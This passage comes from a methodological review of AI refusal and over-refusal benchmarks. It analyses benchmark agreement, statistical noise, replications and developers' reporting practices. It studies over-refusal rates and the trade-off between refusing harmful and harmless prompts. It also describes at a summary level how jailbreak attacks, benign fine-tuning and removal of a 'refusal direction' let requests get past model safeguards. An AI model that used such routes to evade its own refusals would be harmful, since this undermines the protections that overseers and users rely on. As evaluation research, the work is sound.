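| Statistical model | Log-loss on hidden responses | Typical probability given to the actual outcome |
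|---|---|---|
| The same chance for every response | 0.634 | 53% |
| One ability | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three abilities, one per type of prompt | 0.258 | 77% |
| One ability, no copyright prompts | 0.293 | 75% |
| Two abilities, no copyright prompts | 0.278 | 76% |

In all five random splits of the data, three abilities predicted the hidden responses better than one. This result does not depend on the version of item response theory. In the simplest version, with only ability and difficulty, the log-loss falls from 0.330 with one ability to 0.263 with three. HarmBench does not measure a single tendency to refuse, at least as HELM Safety scores it.

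However, a statistical model with one ability and a difficulty for each prompt achieves about five-sixths of the total improvement over a fixed guess. The two extra abilities add the rest. A single HarmBench score is therefore a reasonable rough guide to how a language model will respond to these prompts, but two language models with the same score may have quite different strengths.

Much of the separation comes from copyright. Abilities on direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, but their correlations with ability on copyright requests are only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that whether a model reproduces a book's text depends largely on whether it memorized the book in training. A model that hasn't memorized the text can pass without any tendency to refuse. Copyright prompts also caused most of the trouble in Zhang's experiment with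 the judge's instructions, which is a second reason to report them separately.

Removing them makes the advantage of two abilities over one much smaller, at about 0.015, but the advantage remains in every split. Stewart and colleagues say that this alone does not establish two distinct attributes. For example, contextual prompts are longer and may require more careful reading, which could produce a small difference between models equally inclined to refuse.

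### Matching models from different developers

The same study includes a second test. If HarmBench measured only a tendency to refuse, two models with the same tendency should be equally likely to pass any given prompt, whoever built them. Exam designers find questions that are unfair to one group of students in the same way, by matching students on overall ability and looking for questions on which the groups still differ.

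Stewart and colleagues compared 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic. They grouped the models into three bands by estimated overall ability and compared the developers' pass rates on each prompt within each band. To account for the many comparisons, they simulated 5,000 sets of responses with no developer effect and flagged only differences larger than chance would normally produce anywhere in the benchmark. They flagged 13 of the 398 prompts.

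When they instead matched models on their ability with the same type of prompt, only one flag remained. Suppose, for example, that two models each pass 70% of HarmBench, but one refuses nearly all copyright requests and fewer of the others. Matching on total score treats the two as equally able, so their difference on copyright prompts looks like an effect of the developer. That apparent effect disappears when models are matched on copyright prompts alone, because these two would no longer be matched with each other.

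This account fits the data, but the test can't confirm it because the ability estimates come from the same prompts that the researchers are checking. If one developer had trained its models to be stricter about copyright, matching on copyright ability would remove that difference. The groups are also small, with eleven Anthropic models split across three bands, or about four per band. Models from one developer resemble each other, so these eleven provide less information than eleven unrelated models would.

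The test also can't show that one developer's models are safer. When Stewart and colleagues compared closed models with open ones, they flagged no prompts, although the closed models scored 0.776 on average and the open ones 0.507. Matching by ability removes such overall differences before the comparison.

### Uneven topics

If models have different strengths on different topics, a benchmark's mix of topics affects how they rank. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 sort prompts from the ten datasets that SORRY-Bench draws on into the benchmark's 44 topics to measure how uneven the mix was. Fraud, sexual content, social stereotypes and breaking into computer systems were overrepresented. Prompts about fraud were nearly three times as common as those about self-harm, and crimes involving animals and violations of personal privacy were also scarce. Some datasets had no prompts about legal advice or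 political campaigning.

The mix of prompts in a benchmark can change which model appears to refuse more, even if every response is labelled correctly. Suppose that model A refuses 90% of fraud prompts and 50% of self-harm prompts, while model B refuses 80% of both. On a benchmark with three fraud prompts for every self-harm prompt, both models refuse 80% of prompts. With equal numbers of each, B refuses more, by 80% to 70%. With only fraud prompts, A refuses more, by 90% to 80%.

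Real models differ in this way. Of the more than 50 models that Xie and colleagues tested, only Gemini 1.5 Flash consistently refused to give legal advice. Those refusals would put it well ahead on a benchmark with many requests for legal advice, but wouldn't help its score on a benchmark with none. People also disagree about whether models should refuse to give legal advice, so choosing a benchmark's topics is partly a policy decision.

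The counts do not measure how much of the disagreement between refusal benchmarks comes from differences in topic coverage. Researchers could estimate this by giving every topic the same weight on each benchmark and checking whether the rankings agreed more closely.

### Correlations from small samples of models

In all these comparisons, the number of models limits what a correlation can show, however many prompts there are. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found this limit in its own data when comparing safety benchmarks for AI agents. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful multi-step tasks. R-Judge asks a model to judge whether an agent's recorded behaviour was unsafe.

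Across 18 models, the researchers found almost no correlation (+0.02) between how many of the harmful tasks a model avoided and how well it recognized harmless records as harmless. Their initial comparison, with seven models, had shown a correlation of −0.64, which looked like the agent equivalent of a trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

Wang and colleagues then drew random groups of seven from the 18 models. In a quarter of the groups, the correlation was at least 0.5 in size, whether positive or negative. About as many groups would reach that size by chance if the two rankings were unrelated. The correlation across all 18 models is also unstable, since leaving out one developer's models moves it to anywhere between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer.

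The approximate 95% margins around a correlation of zero show how slowly the uncertainty shrinks:

| Number of models | Margin around a correlation of zero |
|---|---|
| 7 | ±0.75 |
| 18 | ±0.47 |
| 24 | ±0.40 |
| 53 | ±0.27 |

These margins assume that the models are independent. Several versions from one family provide less information than the same number of independent models, so Desai and colleagues resampled whole families when they calculated their intervals. However, they checked their rankings against published HELM results using only three models. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so an average of 0.74 across ten benchmarks is rather weak evidence that the rankings agree.

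The choice of metric can also change a correlation, even when the responses stay the same. R-Judge's official metric, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. A model that calls every record unsafe scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. The correlation with MMLU, a general knowledge test, was 0.76 for F1 but only 0.16 for the share of harmless records that models correctly identified. Someone who looked only at F1 might conclude that the benchmark mostly measures knowledge.

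Wang and colleagues also found one case of real agreement. After they adjusted for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores across 19 models had a correlation of 0.72 with safety on StrongREJECT prompts under attack. The interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, but excludes zero. AgentHarm tests agents with tools and StrongREJECT uses plain text, but both measure harmful compliance. Benchmarks with very different prompts can apparently agree when they score the same behaviour.

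### The conflict over refusal and over-refusal

If some models are simply more cautious than others, those that refuse more harmful prompts should also refuse more harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found a strong correlation of this kind across their 53 models. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) report a correlation of 0.836 between safety on harmful prompts and over-refusal in *SSP-Bench*, a system that writes new prompts for each test so that models can't have seen them in training. But Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between harmful compliance and over-refusal in their audit of open models.

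The gap is smaller than it looks. As the previous section showed, the result near zero depends on a single unusual model, and the audit's rank correlation of 0.31 suggests a moderate trade-off. The scores that Deniz and colleagues print for 24 models give a correlation of about 0.77, not the published 0.836. The published figure may cover only 20 models, because the same passage mentions 190 pairs of models, which is the number of pairs among 20. The paper's safety scores are also inconsistent. Gemma 3 27B responds safely to 85.5% of the harmful prompts in one table and to 13.5% in another, supposedly with the same judge.

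The 95% interval for 0.77 is roughly 0.53 to 0.90, and the interval for 0.31 is roughly −0.14 to 0.65. The intervals overlap, but the two values are about 2.2 standard errors apart, so chance probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

A difference between open and closed models is an unlikely cause, since 43 of the 53 models that Desai and colleagues tested are also open. Individual model families can matter a great deal, however. Deniz and colleagues also list their 24 models' scores on older, fixed benchmarks, where the correlation between safety and over-refusal is only 0.06. Without the five Qwen 3.5 models, the correlation is 0.62 on the old benchmarks and 0.63 on the new prompts, so this family accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two correlations.

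The old safety score does not track safety on the new prompts because it averages seven tests of refusal with two tests that check responses for harmful language. Its correlation with safety on the new prompts is −0.04, compared with 0.85 for the average of the seven refusal tests alone. The Qwen 3.5 models, which refuse a lot, are among the seven safest models on the new prompts but take the last five places on the old benchmarks. They scored only about 42% on one of the harmful-language tests. Deniz and colleagues suggest that refusals leave these tests little text to score. A refusal should pass a check for harmful language, so the low score probably reflects a quirk of the test rather than a danger to users.

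Differences in how researchers score responses to harmful prompts could also explain part of the conflict. Suppose that two models each give harmful help in response to 2% of harmful prompts. One refuses the other 98%, while the second refuses 50% and answers 48% harmlessly, for example by pointing to a helpline. The first probably also refuses more harmless prompts. Across many such models, refusal would rise with over-refusal while harmful compliance stayed flat. This may help reconcile the audit with the results of Desai and colleagues, whose benchmarks mostly score refusal. It can't reconcile the audit with SSP-Bench, which still shows a strong trade-off. SSP-Bench counts any harmless response as safe, so its safety score is one minus the rate of harmful compliance.

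Saturation is a more plausible explanation there. Many models in the audit have rates close to zero on OR-Bench, which weakens any correlation. Deniz and colleagues favored prompts on which models disagreed. Safety scores on those prompts span 47.7 points, compared with 14.1 on the old benchmarks.

Over-refusal scores on XSTest have a correlation of −0.25 with those on the new SSP-Bench prompts, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while OR-Bench scores have a correlation of 0.78 with them. Saturation may also explain this odd result for XSTest, since recent models have little room left to differ on it.

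Selecting prompts that divide models spreads out the scores, but it also favours borderline cases. SSP-Bench's harmless prompts are deliberately close to the line between safe and unsafe, and the strong trade-off that Cui and colleagues found also came from smaller, harder selections of OR-Bench. A well-trained model can refuse clearly harmful prompts and still answer clearly harmless ones. When the prompts are borderline, though, a model that tends to refuse will refuse harmless ones as well as harmful ones.

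The size of the trade-off may therefore depend on how close a benchmark's prompts are to the line between harmful and harmless. To test this, researchers would need to give the same models clear and borderline prompts of both kinds, and have one judge record refusals and harmful answers separately.

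## Replications of published refusal results

Researchers can reproduce a refusal study by sending the same prompts to the same model with the same settings and judge. They can replicate it by rescoring the saved responses with a different judge, writing new prompts for the same model, or sending the same prompts to new models.

| What changes | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Chance, an unreported setting, or a change in the model or judge |
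| The judge | The rate depends on the judge or its definition of harm |
| The prompts | The claim does not extend beyond the original prompts |
| The models | The claim does not extend beyond the original models |

An original result may be correct even if it does not replicate on new prompts or new models. For example, a training method could reduce over-refusal in Llama 2 but not in Qwen.

A failed rerun is worrying, but some labels will change by chance. Suppose a researcher reruns a 500-prompt benchmark and 30 labels change. If the model, settings and judge are the same, refusals should turn into answers about as often as answers turn into refusals. The net change then has a standard deviation of √30, or about 5.5 responses, which is 1.1 percentage points. If 25 labels changed in one direction and only 5 in the other, the refusal rate would change by 4 points. A split at least this uneven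 would happen by chance about once in 3,000 such reruns, so something in the procedure has probably changed.

Replications that use new prompts have more sampling noise. If a model's overall refusal rate is 20%, the rates measured on two random samples of 500 prompts can easily differ by up to 5 points.

### A 43% success rate on GPT-4

StrongREJECT grew out of an attempt to replicate an earlier result. In 2023, Yong and colleagues reported that an attack succeeded on 43% of harmful requests to GPT-4. As an example, they printed the opening of a response to a request for bomb-making instructions. Souly and colleagues sent GPT-4 the same request at temperature zero and collected three full responses. All three began much like the published one, but none contained useful information about explosives. The same team recalls in *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (Bowen, Emmons and colleagues,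 2024) that the first few sentences looked like a successful replication, but after reading the rest, they judged the attack "at best only partially successful".

The replication covered one published example, so it can't show what the 43% figure should have been. It does show that the opening of a response can be misleading.

Souly and colleagues offer two explanations for the exaggerated result: Yong and colleagues counted any response that did not explicitly refuse as a success, and attacks that get past refusal also tend to make a model's answers worse. Human judges labelled the responses in the earlier paper, so the problem was an overly lenient criterion for success rather than automated judging.

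Souly and colleagues tested whether attacks make a model's answers worse, separately from whether they make it more willing to answer. They applied 37 attacks to Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests even without an attack. The attacks that were best at getting past refusal in other models tended to produce the least useful answers from Dolphin. They also applied the attacks to 171 harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o. It normally answered 75% correctly, but nearly every attack lowered its score, and one group of attacks cut it to below 15%.

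This explanation fits a later experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which an attack of the same kind usually avoided a refusal but rarely produced a useful answer.

Bowen and colleagues also report that many attacks with published success rates near 100% scored below 0.2 on StrongREJECT. This is weaker evidence of exaggeration because StrongREJECT scores the average quality of the answers, and the prompts and many of the models were new. Souly and colleagues suspect that developers had trained newer models to resist one of the attacks. An attack could have worked as reported on an older model and still scored poorly in this test.

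### Noise at three stages of an evaluation

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, divide safety evaluations into three stages: the dataset, the algorithm that attacks the model, and the evaluation of its responses. They find noise or bias at every stage.

Datasets are often small, and some papers use only 40 or 50 prompts. Even with 150 prompts, an attack that succeeds on half of them has a 95% confidence interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. To show why this matters, Beyer and colleagues re-examined a 2024 comparison by Guan and colleagues, who reported that OpenAI's o1 improved on earlier models by refusing more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues estimated the underlying counts from a published graph:

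| | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, safe prompts answered | 232 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 12% |
| StrongREJECT, automated judge | 274 of 313 safe | 247 of 313 safe | 0.4% |
| StrongREJECT, human check | 92% safe | 90% safe | 38% |

The gap between Claude and o1 on StrongREJECT nearly disappeared when people checked the automated judge's results. The judge had understated Claude's safety by about 11 points and o1's by less than 5. Beyer and colleagues still accept the original conclusion, because Guan and colleagues also tested the models on larger internal datasets.

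The probabilities in the table assume that the two models' results are independent samples, but both models answered the same prompts. A better test would count the prompts on which only one model failed. On XSTest, o1 failed on 18 prompts and Claude on 28. If they never failed on the same prompt, the probability of a gap this large by chance is about 14%. If Claude failed on the same 18 prompts as o1 and on ten others, it is about 0.2%. The published totals are consistent with both cases, so they don't show whether the models differ on XSTest.

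For the second stage, Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 HarmBench requests. They varied details that papers often leave out, such as the model's numerical precision and the template that formats each message. Five reasonable configurations gave success rates from 71% to 85%. Some of this spread may be chance, since five separate samples of 100 requests with the same true success rate would differ at least this much about 16% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation here because all five configurations used the same requests, but repeated runs would give a clearer answer.

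Other changes had effects too large to be chance. Leaving out the system prompt lowered the success rate from 77% to 47%. In a separate test on Llama 2 7B, a formatting error invisible in the printed text lowered the rate from 91% to 63%. A researcher who made this error while repeating a published attack would wrongly conclude that the original result did not reproduce.

For the third stage, the researchers rescored 5.27 million responses from 25 models with two judges, the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT's small fine-tuned model. StrongREJECT's judge consistently gave lower success rates, as expected from its stricter definition of success. But the size of the gap varied, reaching 25 points for some attacks and 24 for some models, so the choice of judge could change rankings. The researchers had no human labels for these responses, so they could not tell which judge was more accurate.

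Beyer and colleagues acknowledge the reasonable counterargument that small datasets let researchers test new ideas with few resources, and that a large enough effect will show up despite the noise.

### A preregistered study of repeatability

A language model judge may give different verdicts on the same item even when the prompts and settings are exactly the same. Zhu and Zhang (2026) found this in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* while preparing to study whether a model could judge from a partly finished arithmetic solution whether the final answer would be correct. They preregistered the study, fixing its methods and pass marks before collecting the data. The judge first had to give stable readings. It failed in two separate attempts, so the main study never took place.

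In the first attempt, the judge estimated the probability that each of four solutions to a problem was correct. Zhu and Zhang ranked the solutions by these estimates, then repeated some of the requests in the same session. The median correlation between the original and repeated rankings had to be at least 0.90, but it was 0.40. In the second attempt, the judge ranked ten candidates directly. Zhu and Zhang repeated 100 requests at least a day later, and 99 rankings had to match exactly, but only 78 did.

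In both attempts, every request received a valid response. In the second, the repeated requests were byte-for-byte identical, and the provider returned the same information about its model. These checks confirm that the researchers asked the same question in the same way, but not that the provider's computers processed it in the same way.

Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can slightly alter the calculations. Zhu and Zhang could not observe this effect directly, but it fits their results. An overnight update to the model is a less likely cause, since a follow-up found almost the same agreement within a day (80.5%) as between days (80.0%). All four providers they tested had similar problems. Running a model on their own server, with software meant to remove batch effects, helped only when the server was handling few requests.

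Tiny changes in the estimates could change the rankings because many solutions were almost tied. In the first attempt, a repeated estimate typically moved by only 0.007, but the typical gap between the two closest solutions to a problem was about 0.0000000003. For about 84% of the problems, all four solutions were correct or all four were wrong, so there was little to rank. Averaging more readings would not have solved this, since the judge never reached the pass mark in simulations with up to 748,000 requests. Zhu and Zhang conclude that they should have measured the noise before choosing the pass marks, and that a pilot with about 2% of the requests would have been enough.

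Refusal labels should be more stable than these rankings. A ranking of ten fails to match if any two candidates change places, and half of the 22 changed rankings in the second attempt differed by one swap of neighbours. A refusal label changes only if the judge labels the same response differently, which is unlikely for a plain refusal. In Weng and colleagues' experiment on safety policies, rerunning an identical prompt changed 6% to 7% of two judges' verdicts. On a benchmark of 500 responses, random changes at that rate would typically move the overall refusal rate by about one percentage point.

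### The loss of two judges

Sometimes researchers can't rerun a study because part of it no longer exists. Weidener and colleagues ran the main test for *RefusalBench*, a leaderboard for biology prompts, in May 2026. When they tested Claude Opus 4.8 within weeks, on 29 May, they could no longer use two of their three original judge models. One online service had stopped offering NVIDIA's model, and another had blocked access to Cohere's. They replaced NVIDIA's model with one from Microsoft and reached Cohere's through a different service.

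The replacement panel judged two other new models. The leaderboard now ranks 22 models together, although the original panel judged 18, the replacement panel judged three, and a two-judge panel judged one.

Claude Opus 4.8 refused 57% of the benign prompts and Opus 4.7 refused 77%, which suggests that Anthropic reduced over-refusal. The new judges probably explain little of this difference, because nearly all refusals from the earlier Claude models carried the same standard reason label, and almost any judge should recognize a standard refusal. Other comparisons are more doubtful. For example, MiniMax M3 refused 21% of benign prompts according to the new panel, while its predecessor refused 6% according to the old one. If MiniMax's models often give hedged or partial answers, the two panels could easily disagree about them.

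The leaderboard includes a warning about comparisons between panels, but it does not show how much changing the panel affects the results. Researchers could measure this effect by having the new panel rescore saved responses from models that the old panel judged. If Opus 4.7's rate stayed at 77%, the new judges would be unlikely to explain the drop.

Souly and colleagues noted in 2024 that results could become impossible to reproduce if a provider changed a remote judge. Partly for this reason, they also released a judge that researchers can run on their own hardware.

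### New prompts and new models

Researchers can still test a claim on new prompts or models when the original judges are no longer available. Published replications of this kind are hard to find, and in many of them researchers checked their own results. The most useful ones test the claims that fine-tuning weakens refusal and that refusal depends on a single internal direction.

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model to a particular task or style. Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that it could make Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 more likely to comply with harmful requests, even when the training data were harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues tested this claim on Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, using the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench. They used the same two sources of training data as Qi and colleagues and repeated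 each training run with five random seeds.

Compliance with harmful requests rose substantially in every case, but the size of the increase varied. In the most variable case, identically trained versions of Llama complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests, a difference of about 40 requests. A single training run would therefore have been enough to show that fine-tuning weakened refusal in these models, but not to measure the effect precisely.

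Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the same training questions. This raised harmful compliance far less than training on the original answers did, so the new content in those answers seems to matter more than the fine-tuning process itself.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning made models look safer or less safe depending on the benchmark and judge. Longer training generally improved safety, whereas Fraser and colleagues found that it left harmful compliance unchanged or increased it. The paper also notes that a model trained to give only yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers may lose the ability to write coherent text, which makes its safety benchmark responses hard to interpret. Fraser and colleagues used general question-and-answer data, so both results could be correct for the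 kinds of training they cover.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples removed most of the benefit of earlier safety training on the HEx-PHI benchmark. It then reports the same result on WildChat and StrongREJECT, so the effect is unlikely to come from the particular prompts in HEx-PHI. This is weaker evidence than an independent replication because the same team trained the models and chose the extra benchmarks.

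The second claim comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which reports that removing one direction inside a model lets a request bypass refusal. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a direction is a particular pattern in those numbers.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested the claim in several languages. The researchers identified the direction separately from German, Chinese and Thai prompts. In all three models tested, removing any one of these directions nearly eliminated refusal in every language for which the model had effective safety training. The original finding therefore does not seem to depend on English prompts.

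*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Removing the refusal direction reduced a measure of refusal on open-ended questions but barely affected multiple-choice answers. Multiple-choice questions, like those in SG-Bench, are a poor test of refusal, so this result does not contradict the original claim.

Replications on new models can also expose results that hold for only one of them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that manipulating the refusal direction made every response from two small models, Qwen3 and Gemma, begin with typical refusal wording. But when the researchers tested whether a model's internal state reveals that it knows an answer, the same data and code led to opposite conclusions for Llama and Qwen. The researchers therefore recommend testing claims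 about small models on at least two that differ in architecture and training.

These experiments support the claim that one direction strongly influences refusal. It is harder to establish that refusal depends on only one direction, because if refusal needed several patterns at once, removing any one of them could disable it.

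## Surveys of what papers and developers report

Replications like these depend on papers reporting their prompts, settings, judge and the precision of their results. Three reviews have examined how often papers and developers report this kind of information. All three cover more than refusal, so their counts describe the wider field that includes refusal benchmarks.

### Uncertainty in benchmark papers

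For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduce benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini cut these to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read these and accepted 445.

Only 16% of the papers, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The others do not help readers judge whether chance could explain a two-point gap between two models' scores.

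Reviewers make mistakes, so Bean and colleagues had 46 randomly chosen papers reviewed twice. Average agreement over 30 questions was 0.524, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, this corresponds to two reviewers giving the same answer on about 76% of papers. Agreement on the question about uncertainty may have been higher or lower than the average.

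The formula for correcting a judge's errors shows how much such mistakes could matter. If reviewers mistakenly counted 10% of the papers without any statistical analysis as having one, and missed 10% of those that did, the true share would be (16 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 7.5%. If they counted no paper mistakenly but missed 30% of those with an analysis, the true share would be 23%. In both cases, only a minority of papers have such an analysis.

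However, the figure may not apply to refusal benchmarks. Only about 36 of the 445 papers (8.1%) concern alignment, the category that includes contested concepts such as harmlessness. The review also covers only papers that introduce a benchmark. It excludes papers that use an existing one, such as XSTest, to argue that a new training method reduces over-refusal, although such papers make many of the claims about refusal.

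About 35% of the papers compared their benchmark with others that measure similar attributes, so most gave no direct evidence of whether such benchmarks agree. Nearly 43% reused data from existing benchmarks, which makes agreement between benchmarks less informative.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* is closer to the subject, because all 210 benchmarks it reviews concern safety. The researchers coded each benchmark for the risks it covers, how it quantifies them, and how its scores relate to real harm.

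| Feature | Benchmarks out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Acknowledges uncertainty | 198 |
| Tests on a fixed set of data | 186 |
| Covers only known, predefined risks | 170 |
| Uses isolated, single-turn exchanges | 143 |
| Takes definitions or measures from an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 |
| Distinguishes levels of harm | 36 |
| Gives a principled reason for those levels | 14 |

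The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative.

The figure of 198, or 94%, is much higher than the 16% that Bean and colleagues found because the two reviews apply different standards. Papers usually acknowledge uncertainty with a disclaimer. A paper that mentions in its limitations that responses vary, then prints a table of percentages without intervals, would count towards the 94% but not the 16%. The benchmark developers who did try to reduce uncertainty mostly worked on the reliability of the judges, for example by letting several vote.

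Some of the common practices in the table are defensible. Fixed prompts make a test repeatable, and single-turn exchanges are easy to score. The lack of severity levels is more troubling when measuring harmful compliance, because a plain rate counts instructions for a prank the same as instructions for a weapon. Two models that each comply with 5% of harmful prompts could therefore pose very different risks.

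### Datasets on offer and datasets in use

*SafetyPrompts* lists 144 open datasets that developers can choose from. They were published between June 2018 and December 2024, 102 of them in 2023 or 2024. The reviewers began with a public list of 44 datasets, added 51 that other researchers suggested, and found the last 49 by following references. They probably missed some, but they argue that a keyword search would have returned thousands of results and still overlooked relevant datasets.

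To see which datasets developers use, the reviewers took the top 50 entries on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two responses, as of July 2024. These entries came from 29 model releases. Thirteen of the releases reported no quantitative safety results, including that of GPT-4o, the strongest model. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| Safety data used in the release report | Model releases |
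|---|---|
| No quantitative safety results | 13 |
| Open datasets only | 5 |
| Open and undisclosed datasets | 8 |
| Undisclosed datasets only | 3 |

The 29 releases used just 14 open datasets, six of which appeared only once. The most popular were TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods (eight releases), and BBQ, which tests for social bias (six). Neither measures refusal, but Anthropic's report on Claude 3.5 was an exception and included results on XSTest, which does.

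The gap between the 144 datasets and the 14 that developers used somewhat overstates how much they ignored. Some of the datasets are for training as well as evaluation, and some from 2024 appeared after the models were released. Still, most of the use was of just five datasets, all from 2020 or 2022.

The 144 datasets are also not entirely separate, because many reuse prompts from older ones. Of the 59 published in 2024, 34 took some or all of their prompts from older datasets, compared with 10 of the 43 published in 2023. A researcher who picked five of the 2024 datasets at random would have only about a 1% chance of getting five with entirely new material. The reused prompts might come from five different sources, but the researcher would have to check.

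Desai and colleagues, whose correlations between benchmarks appeared earlier, also recorded which of their 56 benchmarks developers reported for 11 commercial releases from April 2025 to March 2026. Developers reported MMLU or its successor MMLU-Pro, both tests of general knowledge, for eight releases and BBQ for three. They did not report any of the sample's refusal or over-refusal benchmarks, which include HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, XSTest and OR-Bench, for any release.

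The companies may still have run refusal tests, since the list leaves out private tests and any public benchmark outside the 56. OpenAI, for example, used a test based on StrongREJECT until GPT-5.4, but the list could not show this because StrongREJECT is not among the 56. The only entry for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro is MMLU, which does not indicate how Google tests refusals. The list does show that a reader who wanted to compare these 11 models on XSTest or HarmBench would have to run the tests or find someone who had.

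### Interviews with five benchmark developers

Counts cannot explain why companies use public benchmarks so little. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked five people who build safety benchmarks about this, four from industry and one from academia. The interviews lasted about an hour each and took place between November 2025 and January 2026.

The participants found it hard to get human raters to agree. One had worked on a mental health benchmark where even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful. His team needed training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling. Another participant saw disagreement as useful information, because stereotypes that matter in one country may not matter in another. She thought a benchmark should cover the range of opinions instead of forcing raters to settle on one.

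The same choice, whether to keep prompts that raters disagree on, arises with refusals. If half the raters consider a prompt harmful, they would call a refusal correct, while the other half would call it over-refusal. Dropping the prompt makes the labels cleaner but removes a borderline case, and borderline cases are often the ones on which current models differ.

The participants from industry also described a gap between published benchmarks and how companies evaluate deployed systems. For safety decisions, their companies relied on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. One participant had released a benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether any model developer had adopted it. He had planned to keep improving it but lost the incentive. Only one of the five regularly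 updated a benchmark after publication.

Five interviews can show that these practices exist and suggest reasons for them, but not how common they are. Even if the five were a random sample and all agreed on something, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all benchmark developers who agreed would run from 48% to 100%. One of the five kept a benchmark up to date, which would give an interval from about 1% to 72%. The sample was not random, because Li and colleagues recruited mostly through their own contacts and social media. They also warn that participants may have wanted to appear competent. None of the five listed refusal as the main focus of their work.

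The industry participants said their evaluations did not use published benchmarks, but OpenAI and Anthropic both reported BBQ scores in releases that Desai and colleagues examined. Companies may publish such scores without basing decisions on them, or the participants may work for other companies.

### Refusal tests in recent system cards

When developers release a model, they often publish a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, both published in September, show how large companies now report refusals. Except in the last row, the table gives GPT-6 Astra's results relative to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5's results relative to Claude Opus 5.

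| Test | Prompts | Score | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Production Benchmarks | Difficult conversations modelled on real use | Share of responses and actions that OpenAI's policies allow | Equal or better |
| OpenAI: over-refusal | Legitimate requests, especially sensitive or easily misread ones | Helpfulness, plotted against safe handling of harmful requests | Better on both |
| OpenAI: static jailbreaks | Fixed prompts that other models wrote to get past refusal | Share of attacks refused | Better |
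| OpenAI: multi-turn jailbreaks | Attackers that adapt to the model's answers | Whether the model avoids unsafe help in every one of n attempts | Better |
| Anthropic: single-turn requests | Requests in areas that its usage policy covers | Share of harmless responses | Slightly lower, mainly on illegal substances |
| Anthropic: over-refusal | Benign requests | How often the model refuses | Rare |

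Both companies use their own evaluations for these results, and both measure refusals of harmless requests as well as responses to harmful ones. Their cards therefore avoid the most basic fault in claims about refusal, which is reporting only one of these measures.

OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for its static jailbreak tests and notes that a decline on hateful image prompts is not statistically significant. Anthropic says a small drop on its election integrity tests is within the margin of error. Both companies therefore calculate uncertainty for at least some of their tests.

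In its description of the Production Benchmarks, OpenAI explains how it chose the conversations, but not how many there are or what judges the responses. The number of conversations matters for interpreting small differences. Suppose a new model responds safely 92% of the time and the old model 90%. If the two results came from independent samples of 100 conversations each, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points, and chance could easily explain the gain. With 10,000 conversations each, the standard error would be about 0.4 points, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

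OpenAI also changed its test sets, introducing the Production Benchmarks because models had nearly saturated the older "Standard" set. It built the new benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI warns readers not to compare the new scores with those in earlier cards, because datasets, policies and judges all change. For comparison, it reruns the latest versions of some older models, so their scores may differ from those published at launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October, has the same headings for challenging prompts and jailbreaks as the Astra card, but the prompts under them may have changed.

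Building a test from an old model's failures makes the test harder, but it can favour the new model. Suppose an old model and a new one each respond unsafely to 10% of conversations, and their failures are unrelated. If the developer collects 500 conversations on which the old model failed, the old model scores 0% and the new one scores about 90%, although the two are equally safe overall. The real effect would be smaller, because models from one developer share weaknesses and an old model may respond safely on a second try.

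OpenAI acknowledges this for its static jailbreak tests. It expected lower refusal rates from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because other models had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. The results are good evidence that Astra resists attacks that worked on its predecessors, but weaker evidence that it would outperform them by the same margin on new attacks.

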